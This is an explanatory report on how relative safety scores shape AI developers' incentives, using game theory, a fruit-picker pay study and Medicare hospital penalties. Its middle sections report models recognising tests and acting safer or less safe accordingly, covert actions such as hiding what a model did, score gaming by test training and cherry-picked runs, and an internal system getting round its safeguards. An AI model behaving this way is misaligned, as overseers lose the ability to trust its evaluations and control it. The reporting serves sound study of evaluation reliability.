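Five companies answered the institute's survey in each of the last two editions, but the share that answered fell slightly, from five of eight to five of nine, because the institute added Mistral. In Summer 2026, Meta began answering, and xAI failed to submit for the first time since the first edition. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer either. Axios reports that Tegmark took the turnout as a sign that companies care, since there had been little or no interest at first.

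Not answering the survey directly affects a company's grade, because answering is one of the ten indicators in the index's information-sharing domain. If the Future of Life Institute's experts had weighted all ten equally, full credit for answering would have raised xAI's score by about 0.4 in that domain and 0.07 overall. That might have turned its F into a D−, since its overall score was 0.65 and a D− requires 0.7.

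But the missing credit can't explain most of xAI's fall from its Winter 2025 grade of D, which corresponds to a score of at least 1.0. Not answering the survey probably also lowered its scores elsewhere, because the 35 questions cover topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing, on which companies often publish little. But reviewers also criticised xAI for missing data on whether its models could automate AI research, and cited reports that people had used Grok to create sexualised images of minors. Z.ai answered the survey and still fell from a D to a D−.

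Meta's rise from D to D+ is just as hard to attribute to its answers, because in the same period it published a more detailed safety framework and carried out more evaluations.

The lead that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held in the previous edition could have discouraged xAI. When the institute released that edition in December 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) described a growing divide between the top three companies and the stragglers, which included xAI. A few months later, xAI stopped answering the survey. It can't have been reacting to Meta's better grade, because the institute sent out the survey in April 2026 and published the new grades in July.

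But Meta also trailed the leaders. It ranked sixth, two places below xAI, and then answered the survey for the first time. The institute's account of the survey gives no reason for either company's change. The leaders' progress may have discouraged xAI, but it did not keep the lower-ranked Meta from taking part.

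## What changes when effort cannot be seen

Developers can see from a published score how a rival's model did on a test, but not how much safety work went into it. This makes it hard for them to enforce an agreement to limit that work. The evaluator usually can't see the work either, so it may reward a developer for a higher score when the model is no safer.

### When developers need to watch each other

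Players can be in equilibrium without seeing what the others are doing, as long as their beliefs about it are correct. In the first game between Ash and Birch, falling a point behind lowers a developer's payoff by 3, leading by a point raises it by 1, and working lowers it by 2. In one equilibrium, both developers stay idle. Suppose Ash can't see Birch's effort but thinks Birch will work with probability q. Ash's expected payoff is −3q if it stays idle and −1 − q if it works, so it does better to stay idle whenever it thinks Birch is more likely to be idle than to work (q below one half).

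In the other version of the game, the developer who leads earns 3 and the one who falls behind loses only 1. Ash and Birch still prefer both being idle (0 each) to both working (−2 each), but each would now gain 1 by working while the other is idle. To both stay idle, they need an agreement and a way to punish cheating.

Suppose Ash and Birch play repeatedly, and each round matters 10% less to them than the one before. If Ash secretly starts working, it gains 1 a round until Birch finds out. Birch then starts working and never stops, and the best Ash can do is go back to being idle and lose 1 a round. Cheating leaves Ash better off overall only if it goes undetected for at least seven rounds. The Johns Hopkins students avoided this problem by waiting together outside the exam room, where each could see at once if anyone went in.

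### Fruit pickers paid against the average

A British fruit farm provides unusually good evidence on whether people hold back when their effort hurts others, and whether they do so when nobody is watching. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2004), in *Relative and Absolute Incentives*, studied 142 seasonal pickers over 108 days in 2002. For the first 54 days, the farm paid each picker according to a relative formula:

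pay = (y/ȳ) × h × (w + c),

where y is the number of kilograms the worker picked per hour, ȳ is the average for everyone in the same field that day, h is the hours worked, w is the minimum wage and c is a constant chosen by the managers. If all the pickers had doubled their speed, none of them would have earned any more. Then, without warning, the farm switched to piece rates, a price per kilogram that supervisors set in advance and couldn't revise at the end of the day.

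The average picker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates, and the quality of the picking didn't fall. Bandiera and colleagues compared the same people before and after the switch, while the tasks, technology and managers stayed the same. They studied only one switch on one farm, so the time of year could have affected the result, but it held up when they controlled for other conditions that changed over the season.

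Selfish workers would also slow down a little under relative pay, because a picker who speeds up raises the average and so lowers their own rate. Like the refund in Garivaltis's exam, this effect shrinks as the group grows. In Bandiera and colleagues' model, N identical selfish workers make √(1 − 1/N) times as much effort as they would under piece rates, which is 29% less for two workers and only 1% less for 50. A 50% rise under piece rates means that the pickers had been working at least a third below their piece-rate level, a larger drop than the model predicts even for two selfish workers.

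The pickers must therefore have been taking some account, but not full account, of the harm their speed did to others. Identical workers who cared as much about each colleague's benefit as about their own would have made no effort, since they would all have received the same pay anyway. The estimates fit a picker who gave their own benefit about twice the weight of everyone else's. Pickers also worked less when more of the people in the field were their friends, especially in small groups, but friends made no difference under piece rates.

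*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, the version of the study published in 2005, found that pickers held back only when they could monitor others and others could monitor them. This looks more like a tacit agreement than kindness toward friends, because kind workers would have held back even when unseen. In a tacit agreement, people cooperate because they expect others to notice and respond if they don't.

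The farm's managers had chosen relative pay because bad weather and poor fields slow everybody down, and comparing workers with each other cancels this out. AILuminate's reference system similarly helps to cancel out the effect of a harder set of prompts. The managers gave up relative pay because they thought productivity was too low.

There are fewer AI developers than there were pickers, which should make a tacit agreement easier. But the pickers worked side by side and lived on the same farm, whereas developers can't watch each other's safety teams at work. If the fruit-farm result applies to companies, developers would find it hard to coordinate on doing less safety work unless they had some other way to monitor each other.

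### Whether scores can take the place of watching

Developers that can't see each other's effort could still use published scores to detect when one of them breaks an agreement to hold back on safety work. Under relative scoring, a developer's safety work hurts its rivals only by raising its own score, so it can't benefit from breaking the agreement without the others seeing the result.

However, developers may not be able to tell from a score whether another developer has cheated. Suppose several have agreed to keep their scores at about 50, luck varies each score with a standard deviation of three points, and cheating adds five points. If they treat any score above 52.5 as cheating, they will accuse an honest developer about one time in five and miss a cheating one just as often. Averaging four tests cuts both error rates to about one in 20, but takes two years if the test runs twice a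 year.

Publishing scores more often, or making the test more precise, would therefore give the public more information about safety but also help developers hold each other to a low level of effort. This is a drawback only if developers' efforts affect one another's grades. Under an absolute score, developers have no reason to want each other to reduce their effort, except where customers compare the results.

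Scores are less useful for enforcing an agreement to be careful. A developer that promises safety work and then doesn't do it wants its score to stay high, and there may be easier ways to keep it high than doing the work.

### Work that the test doesn't measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when a job includes several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them. Its main example is a debate over paying teachers according to students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

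In the model, an employee who puts more attention into a measured task may find it more costly to attend to an unmeasured one. A reward for the measured task then does two things. It encourages more work on that task and draws work away from the other. Leaving aside the cost of exposing the employee to risk, the best reward for a unit of measured work is

B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ is the value of another unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of another unit of unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work the employee gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 6 and k is 0.5, the employer should offer 7. If k is 2, the formula gives −2, so the employer shouldn't reward the measured task at all.

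Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for jobs in which the unmeasured task is essential. They assume that employees will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and that both tasks are equally tiring per hour. Any reward for the measured task, however small, then makes employees spend all their time on it, and their work becomes worthless to the employer. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the employer can measure the measured task perfectly.

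For an AI developer, the measured task may be reducing unsafe answers to the kinds of prompts used in tests. The unmeasured tasks include looking for dangers that nobody has yet written a test for. Developers can't move specialists between these tasks as freely as the theorem assumes, and most have some reasons of their own to care about safety. Work on one kind of task may also make the other easier. If a team builds tools to find failures on a public test and can also use them to search for other failures, k is negative, which strengthens the case for rewarding the score.

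A score can also rise without any useful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 having given her students answers to a statewide test. An AI developer's score can therefore have two parts:

s = x + z,

where x comes from real safety and z from anything that raises the score alone. The evaluator sees only the total, and the public benefits only from x.

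### A better score that hurts rivals and helps nobody

Under relative scoring, z has the same negative spillover as x. In the first example of a moving bar, Ash, Birch and Cedar scored 80, 72 and 58, and Cedar then improved to 79 through safety work. Suppose Cedar instead reaches 79 by training its model on prompts that closely resemble the test, which makes the model no safer in real use. The average still rises from 70 to 77, and Birch still fails.

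To pass again, Birch has to match the average of the other two, which is 79.5. Suppose each point takes four staff-weeks of real safety work or one staff-week of training for the test. The 7.5 points that Birch needs would then take 30 staff-weeks of safety work or 7.5 of test training. If Birch trains for the test and takes the staff from its real safety work, its model becomes less safe while its score rises. The bar is now 79.5, so Cedar, at 79, fails again and has a reason to do more test training.

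Anyone who saw only the scores would think this was healthy competition, because the industry's average has risen from 70 to 79.5. Rivals' efforts could even be complements, each encouraging the other to try harder, without making the public any better off. Birch faces the same pressure to respond even if it knows that Cedar's improvement is artificial, as long as customers don't.

AILuminate's secret prompts prevent developers from training on the exact questions. A developer could still train its model to produce the kinds of answers that the evaluator models tend to label as safe. According to *AILuminate*, people check the evaluator models by rating only a small percentage of the answers. If a small open reference model raised its score this way, the grades of larger models could fall even though their answers hadn't changed.

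### Training for the test and choosing the best result

Models can do much better on familiar tests than on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one safety filter's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public benchmark prompts to 33.8% on new ones. The drop is consistent with overfitting, although the new prompts were also less explicit.

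A developer may be able to raise a model's safety scores without training it on test questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on artificial documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, although they never mentioned that they might be in a test. A developer could produce this effect by accident, because a model's training text may include papers about evaluations.

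Developers can also raise a score by running a test several times in private and publishing the best result. If a model's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs will be about 4.6 points too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, which let a few providers, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test many versions privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred.

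In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to turn an even contest into a 64% chance of winning. The researchers also entered multiple versions on the real leaderboard and found that this could help even when the models were identical. Because the leaderboard ranks models against each other, an inflated score can push down a rival that tested only once. This leaderboard doesn't measure safety, but the arithmetic would be the same for any safety test that let developers choose which result to publish.

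### Models that can tell a test from real use

A developer's score may also be misleading because its model behaves differently in tests than in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell the two apart. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test transcript got a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors.

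These figures measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they think about tests unprompted or change their behaviour. Even this ability is hard to measure. Li and colleagues found that all the models rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than those with other companies' models, so the choice of transcripts can change which model appears best at recognising tests.

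A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to whether it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who relied on unprompted remarks would have thought that test awareness was declining.

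There is some evidence that recognising a test makes a model behave more safely. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to take fewer covert actions, such as hiding what they had done. The training worked on their tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Schoen and colleagues examined this directly and found that reasoning about being tested did reduce covert actions.

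The effect isn't universal. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested it was in a test, compared with 39% otherwise. Two other open-weight models showed the same tendency. The comparisons are between different episodes, so they don't prove that awareness of the test caused the safer behaviour. In one episode, the model reasoned that it might be correct to refuse, but that the test "probably wants the pour done", and it went ahead. A model might also behave worse in a test because its actions have no real consequences.

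If recognising tests does reduce unsafe answers, it affects rivals' grades only when some models do it more than others. In the earlier AILuminate example, 1.0% of Birch's answers were unsafe, against 1.2% of the reference's, and Birch was graded Good. If test recognition halves both measured rates, Birch's grade stays the same, so relative scoring hides the inflation they share. If it halves only the reference's rate, Birch drops to Fair, just as it did when the reference really improved. If it halves only Birch's rate, Birch rises to Very Good without having become safer.

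Newer models recognise tests better, so a developer could gain on its rivals without cheating, just by making its model more capable. None of these studies measured the effect on a published relative grade, so its size is unknown.

More realistic tests should help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of test awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times more often in traditional alignment tests, which look for behaviour the developer didn't intend, than in real use. In simulations of real use, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

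### Two companies deciding how fast to go

Developers also keep their most capable models private for a time, which matters for agreements to slow down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race at full speed). A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

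As long as the more capable company is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once it moves above the threshold, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk can grow as the gap grows. Until then, company i earns profits at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ and Aⱼ are its own and its rival's capability, and α is greater than β. A company's progress thus helps it and hurts its rival, but both earn more if they advance together.

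Fudenberg and Koh focus on two ways of playing this game. In one, both companies always race. In the other, which they call pacing, companies that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one is ahead, it may pause to let the other catch up. Even under pacing, a pair of companies races when it is so far above the threshold that waiting for safety would take too long.

The equilibrium depends on how dangerous racing is. In the simplest case, the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever capability is above the threshold, and there are three regions:

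- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the companies can't pace together permanently.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

At the lower cutoff, the companies would be equally well off racing together or pacing together. Racing makes them progress faster by 1 − g, each unit of joint progress raises profits by α − β, and the extra profit just offsets the risk. The upper cutoff is higher because it applies to a company whose rival will race regardless. If that company slows down, its rival doesn't, so it loses α in profits for each unit of progress it gives up, rather than α − β, and it would slow down only if the risk were greater.

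The middle region resembles the first game between Ash and Birch. Both companies prefer pacing (at the lower cutoff, they are indifferent), but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a company with a small lead gets 0.3448 by racing against a rival that always races, and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. Faster safety progress, greater risk and more patience make pacing easier to sustain.

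### Hidden capabilities

These results assume that each company can always see the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that an internal model becomes visible only when the company deploys it, after a lag of L. A company that secretly speeds up therefore has time L before its rival can react, and builds a lead of L(1 − g). If safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 1/2) and the lag is a year, the lead equals half a year of full-speed progress.

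Putting invented numbers into the paper's formulas illustrates how much this matters. If α is 0.4 a year, β is 0.2, g is 0.5, and the companies discount future profits at 30% a year, the two cutoffs are disaster rates of 10% and 20% a year.

| Disaster rate above the safety threshold | Equilibria when capabilities are visible | Longest lag at which pacing is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | racing | none |
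| 11% a year | racing or pacing | 6 months |
| 12% a year | racing or pacing | 13 months |
| 15% a year | racing or pacing | 38 months |
| 25% a year | pacing | any |

Secrecy does the most damage when the risk is just high enough for companies to want to pace together. In the last row, pacing is still possible under secrecy, because racing ahead is too dangerous even for a company that nobody is watching. But once capabilities are hidden, racing is also an equilibrium in every row, though Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding definition of equilibrium for this part.

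They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models before deployment, which would help developers keep an agreement to slow down dangerous development. But the fruit-picker study suggests that the public is better off if rivals can't monitor each other's safety effort, because monitoring would also help them hold back on safety work.

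The model also assumes that an AI system creates no risk until it is deployed. This is doubtful, because in September 2026 an internal OpenAI system got round its security safeguards. Safety in the model advances at a fixed speed whatever the companies do, so the model can't show how pacing would affect their safety work.

Faster detection doesn't always help either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two companies that can stop permanently but can't restart, where each fears that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If they trust each other moderately, they may both stop early. But if each learns sooner when the other has stopped, it loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so neither may be willing to go first. Stopping early becomes possible again only when detection is fast enough.

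Monitoring safety work is also different from monitoring speed. In September 2026, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Audits may reveal effort that a test score misses, and Gan accepts that they can reduce risk by improving safety. But in Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. In an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety cuts the risk to 53.6%, while a common limit on the share of computing power used to make models more capable cuts it to 4.1%.

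## Evidence from hospitals penalised for relative safety scores

Since October 2014, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has paid less to the quarter of hospitals that score worst on infections and other harm to patients. Like an AI evaluator, Medicare sees the results but not the effort behind them, and it publishes each hospital's scores. This policy, the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, is therefore a large real-world test of a safety standard that depends on other participants' results.

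### How Medicare picks the worst quarter

*Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* lists the six measures that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, uses to score general hospitals. One combines ten complications from Medicare billing records, such as bedsores and falls that break a bone. The other five cover infections, which hospitals report themselves. For each kind of infection, a government health agency divides the hospital's actual number of cases by the number the agency predicted, so a ratio above 1 means more infections than predicted.

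CMS turns these results into a penalty in three steps:

1. It limits extreme results. Any result beyond the 5th or 95th percentile counts as if it were at that percentile.
2. It subtracts the average for all hospitals from each result and divides by the standard deviation. A positive score is worse than average.
3. It averages each hospital's scores. Hospitals above the 75th percentile lose 1% of their Medicare payments for the year.

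A guide to the scoring, CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition (HAC) Reduction Program*, works through an imaginary hospital:

| Measure | Hospital's result | Average for all hospitals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complications | 0.849 | 0.889 | −0.34 |
| Central-line bloodstream infections | 0.922 | 1.048 | −0.77 |
| Urinary catheter infections | 0.112 | 0.998 | −1.85 |
| Surgical infections | 2.795, limited to 2.353 | 0.965 | 1.95 |
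| MRSA infections | 1.366 | 1.001 | 0.71 |
| *C. difficile* infections | 0.919 | 0.979 | −0.17 |

The average score is −0.08, and the cut-off in this example is 0.33, so the hospital keeps its money. It had almost three times the predicted number of surgical infections, but it did very well on urinary infections. The limit on extreme results also gives the hospital less reason to improve, because it could prevent 16% of its surgical infections, bringing its ratio down to 2.353, without changing its score.

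A hospital can improve and still pay the penalty. Suppose there are only four hospitals, with infection ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and Medicare penalises the worst one. If all four cut their infections by a quarter, the ratios become 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 and 1.05. The last hospital is now safer than the third one was before, but it is still the worst, so it pays. If only that hospital had improved, to 1.1, the third would have paid instead, despite getting no worse.

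Hospitals as a group therefore can't reduce the number of penalties, however safe they become. A joint boycott like the one at Johns Hopkins wouldn't help either, because Medicare would still penalise a quarter of them if they all stopped trying.

### The rules in 2026

CMS made no substantive changes to the HAC Reduction Program for fiscal year 2026 (CMS, *Hospital-Acquired Condition (HAC) Reduction Program Fiscal Year 2026 Fact Sheet*) or for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026 (CMS, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026). It expects to penalise 721 of 2,891 hospitals for fiscal year 2027 (HFMA, *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary*, 2026).

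The law requires a 1% payment cut for the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals, as CMS notes, so the agency can't penalise fewer hospitals when safety improves. It did suspend the penalties for 2023 because of the public health emergency, according to KFF Health News' *Look Up Your Hospital* (2023).

The penalties also arrive late. The penalties for fiscal year 2026 ran until September 2026 but depended on infections in 2023 and 2024 and on complications from July 2022 to June 2024. A hospital that became much safer in January 2025 would have kept paying for another 20 months.

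### Hospitals on either side of the cut-off

Luck affects which hospitals are penalised, especially among small ones. Under the rules described in the California Hospital Association's *HAC Reduction Program Analysis Description* (2026), a hospital gets a score for surgical infections once its predicted number is above 1. If the prediction is 1.25, one infection gives a ratio of actual to predicted infections of 0.8, and two give 1.6. Using the averages in CMS's example, the second infection adds 0.19 to the hospital's overall score, which is more than half the distance from an average score to the penalty cut-off.

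The American Hospital Association's *Study* (2018) reported that only 40.6% of the 768 hospitals penalised the year before had scores statistically different from the cut-off. The association helped write the study and opposes the programme, but the result is unsurprising when a single infection can matter so much.

This luck lets researchers test whether the penalties make hospitals safer. A hospital just above the cut-off has nearly the same record as one just below it, but only one of them loses money. If the penalties work, the penalised hospital should improve more afterwards. Sankaran and colleagues made this comparison in a 2019 BMJ paper, which IHPI (2020), a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, cites in a brief on reforming the programme. They used Medicare records from July 2014 to November 2016, covering 15.5 million episodes of care at 3,238 hospitals, including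 708 of the 724 penalised in the first year.

| Outcome | Penalised hospitals | Other hospitals | Estimated effect of the penalty | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital-acquired conditions per 1,000 episodes | 2.72 | 2.06 | −0.16 | −0.53 to 0.20 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 14.4% | 14.0% | −0.36 points | −1.06 to 0.33 |
| Death within 30 days | 9.0% | 9.0% | −0.04 points | −0.59 to 0.52 |

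None of these effects is statistically significant. The confidence interval for hospital-acquired conditions runs from a fall of about 20% of the penalised hospitals' average to a rise of about 7%. The penalty could therefore have done some good that the study wasn't precise enough to detect. If hospitals near the cut-off had responded by giving up, harm should have risen, but the data are consistent with at most a small rise.

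The comparison measures the effect of paying the penalty, not of being threatened with it. Hospitals just above and just below the cut-off face almost the same risk of a penalty in later years, so if that risk made both work harder, the difference between them wouldn't show it.

### Whether the threat made hospitals safer

To find the effect of the threat of penalties, researchers have to compare hospitals before and after the programme began. *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) says that early evaluations reported a fall in hospital-acquired conditions, but that later studies found no clear link between penalties and the quality of care.

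Part of the early improvement may have continued a trend already under way. Sheetz and colleagues used a register of surgical patients in Michigan from 2010 to 2018 and found that safety improved no faster than the existing trend, as summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program Is Not Associated With Additional Patient Safety Improvement*. In *Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked for a change in trend at 618 hospitals across the country and found no improvement in the infections that Medicare targets.

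Hsu and colleagues' result also covers a second Medicare programme, which redistributes money between hospitals according to their results. HFMA explains that this programme gives a hospital points for its level of performance or its improvement, whichever score is higher. A hospital that improved could therefore earn points even if it stayed behind the others, yet infections still didn't fall. This makes it harder to attribute the weak response to the moving standard alone.

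*Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared infections after the two types of surgery included in the score with infections after other surgery, and found no significant difference in how they changed. The data end in September 2015, only a year after the first penalties. The method would also miss any improvement that helped all surgical patients equally, such as better hygiene in operating theatres.

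The response may have been weak partly because a single penalty covers very different harms. Sheetz points out in IHPI's *Federal program that punishes hospitals may not improve patient outcomes* that the steps for preventing falls may have nothing to do with those for preventing bloodstream infections. The penalty is also small. A hospital that receives $100 million a year from Medicare would lose $1 million, so avoiding the penalty would not by itself pay for a prevention programme that cost more than that.

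### Looking for hospitals that gave up

Every penalised hospital loses the same 1%, so the worst hospital in the country gains nothing from an improvement that leaves it in the worst quarter. If hospitals give up when escaping the penalty is out of reach, some should stay in the worst quarter year after year.

Some hospitals are penalised year after year. *The 55 hospitals penalized by Medicare 8 years straight over patient complications*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 55 hospitals paid the penalty in each of the programme's first eight years, while more than 2,000 paid it at least once. If penalties had fallen purely by chance among about 3,000 hospitals, about 2,700 would have had at least one and almost certainly none would have had eight. If the same hospitals had always been worst, about 750 would have had eight penalties and the rest none. The actual figures fall between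 the two. A long run of penalties doesn't prove that a hospital gave up, because the 55 may have tried hard and failed, or treated unusually sick patients.

Researchers have done more direct work on a related Medicare scheme, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Medicare penalises a hospital if its patients return within 30 days more often than similar patients would at an average hospital. This expected rate falls when other hospitals improve. The penalty grows with the excess, up to a cap that is now 3% of payments.

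Zhang, Gurvich and colleagues (2014), in *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, model hospitals that earn money from readmissions and have to spend money to prevent them. In their model, a hospital either lowers its readmission rate to the expected rate and no further, or does nothing if it starts too far above that rate.

Suppose the expected readmission rate is 20%. In the model, a hospital reaches the 3% penalty cap at a rate of 20.6%, so one at 25% has to improve by more than 4.4 percentage points before its penalty rate falls at all. If other hospitals' progress lowers the expected rate to 19%, that threshold rises to 5.4 points, which discourages the hospital. The same change motivates a hospital at 19.5%, which previously paid nothing but now faces a 2.6% penalty that it can avoid by improving by half a point.

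The game can have several equilibria, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this competition can only increase the number of hospitals that, in every equilibrium, would rather pay the penalty than improve. In the published version, *Hospital readmissions reduction program* (2016), Zhang, Gurvich and colleagues fitted the model to more than 3,000 hospitals and estimated that 4% to 13% had no financial reason to reduce readmissions. That range includes hospitals that would also have given up against a fixed target, so it doesn't measure how many gave up because of competition.

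According to the earlier version, the hospitals that were expected to do nothing were the ones that failed to improve. But researchers at Harvard and two Boston hospitals found that the poorest performers reduced readmissions the most, according to Infection Control Today's *Hospital Readmission Rates Decrease Following Passage of Affordable Care Act Financial Penalties* (2016). Luck may account for some of this, because hospitals with an unusually bad result in one period tend to do better in the next even if nothing has changed. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that many of the poorest performers gave up.

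The cap may matter as much as the comparison with rivals. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Does Not Provide the Right Incentives* lists the cap among the features that make this scheme different from relative schemes that work well elsewhere.

### Less harm or less recorded harm

A hospital can also lower its score by looking less hard for infections. KFF Health News' *Preeminent Hospitals Penalized Over Rates Of Patients’ Injuries* reported that Medicare had penalised seven of the 21 hospitals on a well-known list of the country's best. One of them, UCSF Medical Center, said it was penalised because it was thorough in identifying infections. This explanation is self-serving but plausible, since a hospital that tests more patients will find more infections. In the same article, the hospital group Novant Health described real safety work, including using catheters more selectively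 and getting staff to wash their hands more.

CMS has some protection against under-reporting. It says it checks the infection data and gives any hospital that fails the check the worst possible score on the affected measures.

Sankaran and colleagues found no clear fall in recorded conditions at penalised hospitals. They used the hospitals' own billing records, so a fall should have appeared if the hospitals had simply stopped recording harm. A rise in harm could have offset a drop in recording, but deaths are hard to leave out of the records, and they didn't change significantly either. The Michigan register, a separate check that Medicare doesn't use to set penalties, showed no extra improvement. So there is little sign that the penalties led to much safety work or much concealment.

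### Which hospitals pay

In Sankaran and colleagues' sample, penalised hospitals were more often large teaching hospitals and had more poor patients. The pattern remained after CMS changed its scoring method. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,117 hospitals. It found that major teaching hospitals that were also safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor or uninsured patients, were twice as likely to pay the penalty as hospitals that were neither.

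These hospitals may give less safe care, treat sicker patients or look harder for infections, and a comparison at one point in time can't separate the three. Whatever the cause, the penalty takes money from hospitals that may need it for safety work. Hsu and colleagues found no change in the gap in infection rates between rich and poor hospitals, though the penalty could have widened it. Sankaran and colleagues did not find that any type of hospital clearly responded better than the rest.

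### From hospitals to AI developers

With 2,891 hospitals, no single hospital can noticeably move the cut-off, and none knows whose improvement might push it into the worst quarter. Hospitals therefore have almost no reason to hold back to keep the cut-off low, and no practical way to agree to do so. If Medicare's rule applied to the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, it would penalise two of them, and each would know which rival it had to overtake. The hospital studies are a guide to how organisations respond to a cut-off they can't influence, but not to whether a few developers would collude to lower it.

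Hospitals also can't easily leave the scoring system. As the California Hospital Association explains, a hospital that doesn't submit data for an infection measure gets the worst score for it unless it has a waiver. But an AI provider that asked MLCommons to leave out its AILuminate results got no grade. The hospital evidence therefore can't show whether poor scores make participants withdraw when they are free to.

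Hospitals also face a known penalty of 1% of their Medicare payments, whereas a bad grade could cost a developer far more or nothing. Hospitals' weak response to a small penalty doesn't rule out a stronger response to a bigger one. Comparing hospitals on either side of the penalty cut-off also doesn't measure the effect of publicity, because Medicare publishes scores for both groups.

Some of the hospitals' measurement problems are smaller for AI models. Every model can answer the same prompts, whereas some hospitals treat sicker patients than others. If a system gives 120 unsafe answers to AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, chance in the choice of prompts would change that count by only about 11, while one extra infection can double a small hospital's ratio. UCSF's complaint applies more directly when an evaluator relies on developers' own reports, because a developer that searches its models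 for dangerous behaviour and publishes what it finds can look less safe than one that never searched.

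## Scoring rules that keep comparison without rewarding low effort

Medicare's penalties for the worst quarter of hospitals had little visible effect, but economists have good reasons for sometimes scoring people against each other. One is that a comparison removes anything that affects everybody equally. Suppose a new version of a safety test is ten points harder for every developer:

| Test | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Average | Birch's lead over the average |
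|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual version | 80 | 72 | 58 | 70 | 2 |
| Harder version | 70 | 62 | 48 | 60 | 2 |

With a fixed passing score of 70, Birch would fail the harder version, even though its model is as safe as before. If the passing score is the average, it falls along with the scores, so Birch still passes.

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) used this argument to explain why firms might pay workers by rank. But ranking also makes a developer's result depend on its rival's luck. Suppose each developer's luck has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the test is always equally hard, the noise is 3 points when a developer is compared with a fixed bar and 4.2 when it is compared with one rival. If the test's difficulty also varies, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the noise rises to 10.4 against the fixed bar but stays at 4.2 against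 the rival. Comparison with a rival is therefore more accurate than comparison with a fixed bar only if shared luck, such as the test's difficulty, varies more than individual luck.

*A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) proves a similar result for employers who choose the best possible contract of each kind. Paying workers for their own output works better than a tournament when there is no shared shock, but a tournament does better when the shock is large enough. Tournaments also work better in large groups, where individual luck averages out, but AI evaluators have only a handful of leading developers to compare.

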